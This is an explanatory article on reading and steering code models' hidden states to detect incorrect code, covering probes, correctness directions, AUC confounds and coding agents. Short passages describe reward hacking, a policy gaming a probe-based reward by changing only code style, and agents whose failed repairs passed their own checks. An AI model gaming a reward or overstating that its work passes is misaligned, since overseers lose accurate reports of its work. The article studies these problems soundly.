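# Steering code generation with a model's own internal error-detection signals

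## What is an internal error signal, and what can be done with it?

An internal error signal is any quantity, computed from a language model's activations, that predicts whether the model's code is wrong. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model calculates while producing its output. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why such a signal could be useful. The task was to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. CodeLlama 7B, a small open model for code, gave the correct program a lower probability than one that started its loop at position 1 and so went through the odd positions instead. Asking the model how confident it was did not put the correct program first either. A follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026),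 reports that a score computed from the activations ranked the correct program first.

### From prompt to hidden states to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, typically thousands of them) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens next as a running sum. Every token position has its own vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds two things to it. An attention block brings in information from the current and earlier positions, and a feed-forward block then transforms what has accumulated at that position. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as

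$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The vector $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, or activation, at layer $\ell$. The model converts the last layer's hidden state into one number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities. The software running the model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

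A 200-token program in a 32-layer model has 6,600 hidden states to choose from, or 33 per token, counting the one that enters the first layer. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the state at the last token can draw on the whole program. Many researchers use that state, while others average over all the tokens of the answer. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues choose the layer by trying each one on a held-out set of tasks and keeping the best. The probe in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reads the signal before the model writes any code, using only the hidden state of the prompt.

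### Tests as the yardstick

Code has an advantage over most text that models produce because it can be run. The standard rule counts a program as correct if it passes the task's test suite and incorrect if it fails. Most published figures on internal signals for code use this rule, so its faults affect those figures.

Tests can be too lenient. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, had an AI coding agent write new tests for 106 problems from AtCoder, a programming-contest site. Of 20,375 submissions that the site had accepted, 589 (2.9%) failed on a valid input missing from the official tests. Adding four more agents raised the count to 906.

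Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from a benchmark built on real bug reports. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the task description of 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests import a function by a name that does not appear in the description, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI had picked problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, so the rate across all 500 problems in the benchmark is presumably lower.

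Outside benchmarks, adequate tests may not exist. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) lists incomplete suites, missing references and vague requirements among the obstacles in real development. Even good tests can be slow to use. A full suite can take from several minutes to hours, according to *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), and every project needs its own working environment before any test will run. Letting the agent choose its own tests does not solve the problem. Among repairs by two commercial coding agents that failed the official evaluation, 81–100% had passed the agent's own checks.

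Skipping the tests saves little time, though, when the agent's own work takes far longer than scoring. *Dockerless* (2026) reports that coding agents in training take an average of 2,308 seconds per attempt, while scoring the result takes only 41–180 seconds across three methods, one of which is running the tests. A better reason to use an internal signal is that it could help when nobody has a trustworthy test. But the usual ways of building a signal need labelled examples, and the labels come from tests, so a signal fitted to lenient tests will predict whether code passes lenient tests rather than whether it is correct.

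### Probes and directions

The simplest way to build a signal is a probe, a small classifier that learns to read one property from hidden states while the language model itself stays fixed. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, use logistic regression:

$$p(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, and training picks the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that programs that passed their tests score near 1 and those that failed score near 0. Campos and colleagues trained their probe on 512 examples of each kind. Since the probe can only multiply and add, it can tell correct programs from incorrect ones only if their hidden states separate along a straight line.

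One can also skip the classifier and compute that line outright. Average the hidden states of the correct programs, average those of the incorrect ones, and subtract:

$$v = \text{mean}(\text{correct}) - \text{mean}(\text{incorrect})$$

The vector $v$ is a correctness direction, and a new program's score is the dot product $v \cdot h$. (Some researchers divide by the length of $v$, which changes the scale and not the ranking.)

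Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues used another common method, the first principal component. It requires a correct and an incorrect program for each task. The method takes the difference between the two programs' hidden states for each task, subtracts the average difference from each one, and finds the direction along which the results vary most. The sign of this direction is arbitrary, so the last step is to check it on labelled examples and flip it if the correct programs mostly score low.

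The mean difference keeps everything that distinguishes the two groups on average, including length or coding style if correct programs are shorter or neater. The principal component keeps only the dominant axis, so it loses correctness if something like formatting varies more from pair to pair. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that adding the mean difference to the negative states brings them closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. They also note that if every pair differed by exactly the same vector, the mean difference would recover it perfectly, but the principal component would not exist because the differences would not vary.

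Im and Li tested behaviours such as refusing a request, not code. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues tested code and found that the mean difference performed best on both benchmarks they tried, but the choice of recipe accounted for only 14% of the variation in accuracy on one and 3% on the other. The place in the model where the signal was read and the wording of the prompt often mattered more.

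### A worked example in two dimensions

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the hidden states of correct programs average (3, 1) and those of incorrect programs average (1, 2). Then $v$ = (2, −1). The correct average scores 2×3 − 1×1 = 5 and the incorrect average scores 2×1 − 1×2 = 0, so the midpoint is 2.5. A new program with the state (1.5, 1.5) scores 2×1.5 − 1×1.5 = 1.5, which is below 2.5, so the signal marks it as wrong.

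The principal component can give a different result from the same averages. Suppose the averages come from three pairs, with differences (2, 3), (2, −3) and (2, −3). The average difference is still (2, −1), but all the variation is in the second coordinate, so the principal component is the vertical axis. It points downwards because the correct program has the lower second number in two of the three pairs. Along (0, −1), the new state scores −1.5, exactly halfway between the averages at −1 and −2, so the signal favours neither class. This direction also gets one of the three training pairs the wrong way round, while $v$ gets all three right.

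So far we have only read the state. We can change it by adding half of $v$, which moves (1.5, 1.5) to (2.5, 1). The new state scores 5 − 1 = 4, well on the correct side, but the program may not be any better. Adding 0.5$v$ raises the score of any state by 2.5, whatever the code, so the increase gives no information about this particular program. Whether the program improves depends on how the later layers respond to the change, and a direction that is good for reading a property need not be good for changing it.

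### Measuring the signal and the model

The cut-off of 2.5 was a choice, and a fair measure of a signal should not depend on that choice. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct program scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. If three correct programs score 5, 4 and 1, and two incorrect ones score 3 and 0, the correct program scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

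Pooling programs from many tasks can inflate a signal's AUC, because a signal that only identifies hard tasks will then score well. Campos and colleagues measured this effect in signals trained on one programming language and tested on another. The AUC was 0.67–0.81 with all tasks pooled, but 0.58–0.64 when they compared only programs written for the same task.

Pass@1 measures the model itself, as the share of tasks it solves with a single generated program, judged by running the tests. Because generation is partly random, *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of training with unreliable checkers, averages pass@1 over five independent runs. Even a signal with an excellent AUC raises pass@1 only if acting on the signal produces better programs.

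### Two rival signals

Two alternatives to activations can be measured without looking inside the model. The older one is token probability. The common version averages the log probabilities that the model gave to each token of the program, so that length alone doesn't decide the result. This measures how likely the model is to write the program, not whether the program works.

The other is the confidence that a model states in words when asked. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues tried a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high" and a true-or-false question about the program. The distinction is less clear for the true-or-false question, because they scored it by the probability of the word "True". That is also a token probability, but of a verdict about the program rather than of the program's own text.

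Both alternatives also depend on hidden states, since the model computes every output from them. But an activation-based signal might add information that is present midway through the model and doesn't reach the output. Campos and colleagues found some sign of this in Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model for code. When they trained and tested a probe on the same programming language, it predicted whether a program would pass with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.76 for the probability that the model answered "Yes" when asked whether the code was correct. Reading hidden states requires the model's weights, so outside researchers do this work on open models.

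### Five uses

The least invasive use of a score is selection. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n programs, the signal scores each one, and the user keeps the program with the highest score. Guided decoding uses the score while the program is still incomplete, favouring continuations that score well.

Activation steering performs the addition from the worked example inside a running model. It replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ at a chosen layer, often at every token the model generates, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. All later computation then uses the altered state. A signal can also be used to flag possible errors, so that a low score triggers either a revision by the model or a slower, more reliable check of the program.

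The remaining use is as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model is the policy, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Each answer it generates receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. For code, the reward normally comes from a verifier, an external check such as a test suite. A teaching example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the program to a temporary folder, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Training on an internal signal replaces that number with a score computed from the model's activations.

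Any such number is a stand-in for what the developers want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training with human ratings, describes its own reward signal as "at best a proxy objective". A policy can learn to raise the proxy without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The usual precaution is to charge the policy for drifting. In *Sparsity Curse* (2026) the training objective takes this form:

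$$\text{average reward} - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference model})$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the same model before this training began, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. With $\beta$ = 0.1, if a policy's average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while its divergence rises from 0 to 2, the penalty of 0.20 outweighs the 0.10 gain in reward, and the objective falls. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training recipes omit the penalty, and the experiments in *Rate or Fate?* set it to zero to isolate the effect of the reward.

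## Do a model's activations show that its code is wrong?

All five uses depend on a usable signal in the activations. There is one, but it is weaker than the headline figures suggest. For short functions, a small classifier that reads hidden states predicts whether code will pass its tests clearly better than guessing, as long as the new tasks resemble its training data. Researchers have also found a signal in coding agents, which edit real projects over dozens of steps, but much of it may reflect how hard the task is rather than whether a particular attempt is going wrong.

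### Single functions

In *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested five open code models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters: two sizes of DeepSeek Coder, two of Code Llama, and Magicoder. Each model wrote ten programs for every task in the benchmarks HumanEval (164 short problems), MBPP (500 short problems) and DevEval (1,825 functions that must fit into existing software projects). They labeled each program correct or incorrect using the benchmarks' own tests.

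Their probe, OPENIA, takes the final layer's hidden state at the last generated token and passes it to a neural network with two small hidden layers. They compared it with classifiers built on CodeBERT and CodeT5+, two older models that turn the text of a finished program into a vector. They also asked OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini to judge each program.

Bui and colleagues trained OPENIA on 90% of a benchmark's tasks and tested it on the rest, where it correctly classified 73–79% of the programs. Always guessing the more common outcome would score 57–64% on MBPP. The CodeT5+ classifier reached 66–70%, so the hidden state seems to provide information that reading the text alone does not. o4-mini scored 75–86%, but OPENIA takes only 0.6 milliseconds per program once the hidden state is available.

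OPENIA's accuracy is higher on DevEval, at 0.75–0.86, but answering "incorrect" every time would score 0.75–0.88 on the full benchmark, because the models failed most of the tasks. The F1 score is a fairer measure here. It combines how often a classifier's verdicts are right with how many of the relevant programs it catches. OPENIA's F1 is only about 0.01–0.09 higher than the constant answer's.

The probe's performance on different kinds of error gives some idea of what it detects. F1 was 0.86 for programs that used undefined names but 0.73 for those that ran past the end of a list, a fault that often depends on the input, though there were only 19 programs of the second kind. OPENIA also did better on easy and hard tasks than on medium ones. Bui and colleagues attribute this to the model's confidence, but a classifier that partly detects task difficulty would produce the same pattern, because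 difficulty is a good guide to whether code is correct when a task is very easy or very hard, and a poor one in between.

The best layer and token for reading the signal varied, and the best layer was usually earlier than the final one. On standalone functions, the best results came from layer 28 of 32 in Magicoder, layer 16 in Code Llama and layer 20 in DeepSeek Coder.

### Letting the classifier choose the layer and token

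Largely the same team then built a probe that learns where to look. AutoProbe, from Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, starts with four tokens: the first and last of the whole answer, and the first and last of the code inside it. For each token it takes the hidden state at every k-th layer. In a 32-layer model with k = 4, that makes 32 states. Each state $h_i$ then receives a weight:

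$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{w \cdot h_i + b}}{\sum_j e^{w \cdot h_j + b}}$$

This is the softmax function again. With only two states, scoring 2 and 0, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. AutoProbe multiplies each state by its weight, merges the results into one vector (by adding them up, for instance) and passes that vector to a classifier. Training adjusts $w$, $b$ and the classifier together, so states that help predict the test result get more weight. The weights depend on the states, so they can differ from one program to the next.

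In a trial with CodeGemma 7B on MBPP, using learned weights for the model's states raised F1 from 0.69 to 0.76. Reading every token instead of four lowered F1 and needed up to 300 GB of memory instead of 16.5 GB. Logistic regression did as well as the neural network (0.77 against 0.76), so a linear classifier seems to be enough once the right states have more weight.

One MBPP task shows the problem with reading activations at a fixed token position. The task is to check whether a number is the difference of two squares. Code Llama, DeepSeek Coder and Magicoder each wrote nearly the same wrong function, which checks for a sum of two squares. AutoProbe flagged all three versions, but OPENIA flagged only Code Llama's. Vu and colleagues attribute OPENIA's misses to the last token, which was "correctly" in Code Llama's answer and "False" in the other two.

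Both probes do worse on a benchmark they weren't trained on. The table shows their accuracy on HumanEval after training on MBPP. The second column shows the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome, calculated from the published counts of correct and incorrect programs.

| Model that wrote the code | Commoner outcome | OPENIA | AutoProbe | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
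| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Code Llama 7B | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Code Llama 13B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Magicoder 7B | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.91 |

For DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and Magicoder, both probes do worse than a constant answer. The signal may still be present, because accuracy depends on the cut-off. These two models solved a larger share of HumanEval than of MBPP, so a cut-off learned on MBPP may be wrong for HumanEval. Bui and colleagues also blame the change in prompt format. In a preliminary experiment, training on mixed prompts raised accuracy from 0.68 to 0.72. Still, o4-mini is far ahead in every row. It may have seen HumanEval's published solutions in training, which would help explain why it did less well on the held-out tasks of the earlier test.

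Probes probably transfer between programming languages less well than their test scores suggest. Vu and colleagues trained two probes, AutoProbe and OPENIA, on all but one of the languages in a multilingual version of HumanEval, then tested them on the language left out. F1 averaged 0.80 for AutoProbe and 0.76 for OPENIA. But the benchmark uses the same problems in every language, so a probe could score well by learning which problems are hard for DeepSeek Coder, the model that wrote the code.

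Probes transfer poorly between models. Vu and colleagues trained AutoProbe on two models' hidden states and tested it on a third. When the third model was Code Llama, F1 was 0.52, compared with 0.77 for a probe trained on Code Llama itself. F1 was 0.68 for Magicoder and 0.66 for DeepSeek Coder. For now, training a probe for a new model requires labelled programs from that model.

### Tracing an error to a line

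A single score does not show where a program goes wrong. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to judge each line separately, using Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They replaced the model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which are trained to approximate a block's output using a few active features. They then built an attribution graph for each line. The nodes include the active features, and each edge measures how much one node contributes to another. "Error nodes" represent whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. They summarized each graph in statistics, such as the number of features per layer and the density of connections, and trained decision trees to classify the line from those statistics.

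The AUC was 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java, while measures based on token probabilities had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.58. When the training and test languages differed, the AUC fell to 0.53–0.62.

The labels make these figures hard to interpret. They came from another language model, GPT-4o, not from tests. GPT-4o was told to mark every line after the first violation of the task as wrong too, so late lines are more likely to count as errors. A graph also tends to grow as the program gets longer, so the classifier could do better by recognizing late lines. Performance rose to nearly 0.92 on the longest programs, as one would expect if position helped. He and colleagues did not compare the graphs with an ordinary probe, so it is unclear whether the graphs detect errors any better.

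The graphs do identify a possible cause of an error. In the one example that He and colleagues work through, Gemma wrote a binary search that set `high = mid`, which can loop forever. They traced the line to a single feature, and when they switched that feature off, the model wrote the correct `high = mid - 1`. They give no success rate over a larger set of bugs.

### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop, using the results to decide what to do next. One complete attempt is called a trajectory. The program keeps changing during a trajectory, and much of the project never enters the model's context.

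Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, recorded 22,714 trajectories on 1,231 tasks. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified (500 bug reports from Python projects) and SWE-bench Pro (731 harder tasks in several languages). Two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, attempted each task up to ten times. The median trajectory had 52 steps but only two edits.

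After every edit, Silva and colleagues saved the program and checked four properties: whether it parses or compiles, whether it passes the full test suite, whether it fails fewer tests than at the start, and whether it breaks a test that used to pass (a regression). They stored a hidden state for every fifth token and trained logistic regression on five of the 40 layers. No task appeared in both the training and test sets. The table gives the AUC at the best layer.

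| Property of the current program | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Passes all tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Breaks a passing test | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50, so the results do not come from a classifier flexible enough to fit any labels. The signal for test results was weakest at layer 1, peaked in the middle layers and dropped somewhat at the last layer. For Qwen on SWE-bench Verified, the AUC for passing all tests was 0.65 at layer 1, 0.83 at layer 31 and 0.75 at layer 40. The probes also worked on the other benchmark without retraining, with a best-layer AUC of 0.65–0.78 for passing all tests.

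The compilation result is less convincing. On SWE-bench Pro, the layer 1 probe scored 0.76 for Laguna, almost as high as the probe at the best layer. The model has done little processing by layer 1, so the probe may be responding to something superficial, such as the programming language. When Silva and colleagues applied these probes to SWE-bench Verified, where nearly all the programs parse, the scores fell close to chance.

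The labels also make the other three rows harder to interpret. Until the agent makes its first edit, every token carries the label of the original project, which fails the task's tests by design and has no fixed or broken tests. A probe can therefore score above chance on all three properties just by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet.

### Does the signal run ahead of the edits?

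Silva and colleagues trained new probes to predict a property that the agent's program would have k steps later, for k up to 50. For Laguna and the full test suite, the AUC started at about 0.77 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.82 on SWE-bench Pro. It dropped to about 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps, and had levelled off near 0.52 and 0.60 by 50 steps. Silva and colleagues conclude that the model represents the outcome of its edits up to roughly 25 steps ahead, and they call this its latent programming horizon.

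But a label stays fixed until the next edit. If an agent edits the code at step 20 and not again until step 60, the labels at steps 30 and 55 are the same. A probe that only detects the current label at step 30 can therefore appear to predict the label 25 steps ahead.

A simple model shows how little persistence is needed. Suppose the present label survives for k steps with probability $r$, and is otherwise replaced at random, with the same overall share of passes. A probe that reads only the present would then score

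$$\text{AUC}_k = 0.5 + r\,(\text{AUC}_0 - 0.5)$$

$r$ needs to be only 0.19 for an AUC of 0.77 to become 0.55, and only 0.47 for 0.82 to become 0.65. These values are not estimates, because real labels do not change at random, but they show that an AUC of this size at 25 steps is possible without foresight.

Task difficulty is a second possible explanation for the plateau. If the hidden state indicates that a task is hard, it can be used to predict that the program will still be failing 25 or 50 steps later. Difficulty can be a strong predictor, since even a prompt-only probe can predict success.

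None of the controls rules out persistence or difficulty as an explanation. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe can fit noise. Splitting by task stops the probe from memorizing tasks, but it could still detect that an unfamiliar task is hard. Silva and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a limit of 15 steps, which shows that the pattern does not depend on leaving out short trajectories. To test for persistence, they would need to count only cases in which an edit falls between the prediction and its target, and to test for difficulty, they would need to compare attempts at the same task.

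### Ten attempts at the same task

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) made the second comparison, using the trajectories that Silva and colleagues collected on SWE-bench Verified. Its example of how pooling inflates an AUC uses two tasks from Django, a Python web framework. An agent solved one task in nine of ten attempts and the other in only one of ten. Scoring every attempt by its task's failure rate gives an AUC of 0.90 across all 20 attempts, but exactly 0.5 within either task, because all ten attempts at a task have the same score.

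The pooled AUC is based almost entirely on pairs of attempts at different tasks. In the Laguna data, only about 0.07% of the pairs came from the same task. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026), which studies reasoning problems rather than coding agents, notes that there are no same-task pairs when each problem has only one attempt. In that case, a high AUC cannot show that a probe detects anything about the attempt itself.

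Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cut each trajectory after one, three, five or ten turns and trained linear probes to predict whether the attempt would succeed. Among attempts at the same task, the average AUC was 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. Only one combination of layer and turn differed significantly from chance, with an AUC of 0.551 for Qwen. The probing method worked, since it scored 1.0 when the researchers planted a feature that indicated the outcome. The hidden states also encoded which project the agent was working on (AUC up to 1.00) and how long the trajectory was, both of which help predict success across tasks.

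This weakens the case for a long horizon but doesn't settle it. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted the final outcome from only the first ten turns, whereas Silva and colleagues used whole trajectories to predict the program's state at a given step. A hidden state late in a trajectory, after several edits and test runs, could well carry information about the current code. There is some behavioural evidence for this, since simple features such as message lengths and error words stayed near chance early in these trajectories but reached a same-task AUC of 0.656 once the attempt was complete. Nobody has yet reported the equivalent figure for hidden states late in a trajectory.

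Early signals are also far too weak to act on. In simulations with the Laguna data, stopping attempts that seemed likely to fail saved enough computation to solve more tasks only when the same-task AUC reached about 0.84–0.93.

### Frontier models

The single-function studies used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and Silva and colleagues used two medium-sized models with one agent program. They expect to find the same representations in frontier models but say this has yet to be shown. Outside researchers cannot check because they lack those models' weights.

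The available evidence does not show whether errors would be easier or harder to detect in a stronger model's activations. Qwen's AUC for predicting whether code passed all tests was about 0.10 higher than Laguna's, so some models encode the outcome in a more readable form than others. But Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stronger agents' failures were harder to predict from what the agents wrote and did. Across 17 models, the same-task AUC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. A strong model's activations might still reveal errors that its behaviour does not, but only if the model represents its own mistake and makes it anyway. If the strongest models fail mainly because they do not recognize the mistake, a probe may have little to detect.

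## Does the signal track correctness, or something that usually goes with it?

A probe can use anything that separates passing programs from failing ones in its training data. This could be correctness, but it could also be the difficulty of the task, the length of the prompt, the style of the code or who wrote it. A probe that relies on one of these other properties can have a high AUC, but it would not be much help in improving code.

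A probe that only detects hard tasks cannot be used to choose between candidates for the same task, and as a reward it would score good and bad attempts equally. Prompt length has the same limitation, because all attempts at a task share a prompt.

Style varies between programs, so a probe that detects style can rank them. If the correct programs in the training data tend to be short, the probe will score short programs higher, including wrong ones. A policy trained on those scores could then raise them by changing only the style of its programs.

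A probe can confuse authorship with correctness when the correct and incorrect programs come from different sources. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues built the original correctness direction from pairs of a benchmark's reference solution and a model's failed attempt. A probe could separate these pairs by recognizing which program the model wrote. That wouldn't help in practice, because the model usually writes all the candidates.

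### Removing the effect of prompt length

Carlo Di Cicco, an independent researcher, controlled for prompt length in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model with 36 layers, wrote one program for each of 444 programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, and 40.1% of the programs passed. A logistic regression probe used the hidden state at the last prompt token, before Qwen had written anything, to predict whether each program would pass.

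The mean AUC was 0.881 over 50 random splits of the tasks. Each split held out a fifth of the tasks for testing, and the layer was chosen using only the rest. A classifier that used only the number of tokens in the prompt scored 0.657, so prompt length does help predict success.

To remove its effect, Di Cicco treated each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state separately. The first step was to fit a straight line to the training tasks that predicts the number from the prompt length. The next was to subtract that prediction from the actual value, in the training and test tasks alike:

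$$\tilde{h}_d = h_d - (a_d + b_d\, n)$$

Here $n$ is the prompt length in tokens, $h_d$ is the $d$-th number in the hidden state, and $a_d$ and $b_d$ describe the fitted line. If the line is 1 + 0.01$n$ and a prompt has 300 tokens, the prediction is 4, so an actual value of 4.6 leaves a remainder of 0.6. The last step was to train a new probe on these remainders.

The new probe's AUC was 0.842, so a linear effect of length explains little of the signal. A nonlinear effect probably explains little more, since three nonlinear classifiers given only the length scored 0.642–0.657. The subtraction may even have removed some information about correctness that varies with length.

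However, it leaves everything else about the prompt in place. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used a tougher baseline on LiveCodeBench. They trained probes on the prompt's hidden states to predict whether at least one of five attempts would pass, and compared them with a TF-IDF classifier, which uses only the words in a problem and gives more weight to unusual ones.

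| Model | Probe | Words in the problem | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

A problem's vocabulary predicts success nearly as well as the model's hidden state does, and slightly better for one model. Qwen3-4B was not among the models tested, but the result suggests that a probe could reach an AUC not far below 0.88 by recognizing the type of problem.

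A probe could also predict failures more accurately by detecting which tasks call for long answers. Di Cicco stopped each attempt after 1,024 new tokens, so a program that needed more would presumably fail even if its logic was sound.

### Difficulty for one particular model

Two answers to the same task share the hidden state of the prompt, so a signal computed before the model writes any code cannot rank them. It can measure how hard the task is for this model, which differs from how hard people find it. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared the two kinds of difficulty on about 4,000 maths-contest problems, not code, using ratings calculated from students' results for human difficulty. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the probes' predictions matched the true order of the problems at 0.83–0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40–0.64 for the model's own success rate. Even so, the probe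 for the model's own difficulty predicted its failures better than the human ratings did.

More reasoning made success harder to predict with a linear probe. When OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B moved from low to high reasoning effort on maths problems, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached an AUC of 0.76 at high effort, so much of the information was there, but in a form the linear probe could not fully use.

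A difficulty signal is useful for deciding which model should handle a question, even if it carries no information about any particular answer. On the maths benchmark MATH, Lugoloobi and colleagues sent easier problems to cheaper models and matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

### The repair result that disappeared

An earlier version of Di Cicco's study also tested repairs by giving Qwen its own code and the error message after each failure and having it try again. Qwen's hidden state appeared to change in a different direction when the repair succeeded (108 cases) than when it failed (138 cases). The vector separating the two groups had a length of 14.22, compared with an average of 4.31 when the labels were shuffled. Removing the effects of code length, prompt growth and type of failure roughly halved the vector's length, but it was still well above the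 result for shuffled labels.

The revision withdrew this finding because Qwen repaired far too few tasks to estimate a direction in 2,560 dimensions. It repaired only 20 of 266 failed tasks within five attempts, 14 of them at the first repair.

In the earlier version, 14.0% of the 444 tasks passed at the first attempt and 29.1% of the remainder passed at the second, about 173 in all. In the revision, 178 passed at the first attempt. Many of the earlier "repairs" were therefore probably tasks that Qwen could already solve, where the first attempt had failed for some reason other than the program's logic. The direction may have been real but had little to do with debugging. Shuffling the labels or controlling for length can't reveal that the labels themselves measure the wrong thing.

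### Same task, same author

Comparing attempts at the same task rules out task difficulty and prompt length as explanations for the signal, and having one model write all the attempts rules out authorship. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) did both in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*. They kept only tasks with at least one passing and one failing attempt, then measured how often a mean-difference direction scored the passing attempt higher than the failing one.

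The AUC was 0.677 for Qwen2.5-Coder (448 attempts at 56 tasks) and 0.842 for DiffuCoder-7B (only 95 attempts at 19 tasks). DiffuCoder is a diffusion language model, which fills in and revises a partly masked program over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Both figures are somewhat inflated because Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer using the same scores they reported.

So there is a signal that neither difficulty nor authorship explains, but it may be little more than the model's ordinary confidence. On the same attempts, the average log probability of Qwen's tokens scored 0.703, slightly better than the probe. For DiffuCoder, a measure of how certain the model was about each token scored 0.838, almost the same as the probe.

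Campos and colleagues found a gap between pooled and same-task scores across programming languages, and a similar gap appears across benchmarks. Signals trained on either LiveCodeBench or BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical tasks that call software libraries, transferred fairly well to the other, but largely because they identified problems the model tends to fail.

Differences in style can still explain a signal when the answers being compared are for the same task. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives an example from question answering, not code. In 78% of 237 pairs of answers to the same question, the correct answer stated its conclusion later than the incorrect one. A probe picked the correct answer in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the others, so it seems to have detected timing more than correctness. A classifier that used only word frequencies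 in the same stretch of text did as well as the probe.

### 576 ways to build a direction

If correctness were a single property in a fixed place in the model, the best way of extracting it on one benchmark should also work well on another. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues tested this with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks, HumanEval and BigCodeBench. They varied:

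- the method (mean difference or principal component)
- the hidden state (the last token's, or an average over the response)
- the prompt used when fitting the direction (three versions) and when testing it (two)
- the source of the training pairs (the same benchmark, another benchmark called MBPP+, or tasks and programs generated by a language model)

With four models and two benchmarks, that makes 576 configurations. Each used the direction to pick the correct program out of four, so random guessing would score 25%.

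The best configuration on BigCodeBench read the mean-difference direction averaged over the response, with a neutral prompt that showed only the task and the program. It scored 71–77% across the four models, compared with 40–43% for the original study's method. Reading the same direction at the last token lowered the score to 48–54%. On HumanEval, the last token did better, scoring 65–75% compared with 50–64% for the average.

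The prompt mattered just as much. Another prompt asked the model to consider "the amount of correctness" in the code. A direction fitted with that prompt at the last token scored 63–69% on BigCodeBench when tested with the same prompt, but 37–55% with the neutral one. The mean difference was the only choice that was generally better on both benchmarks.

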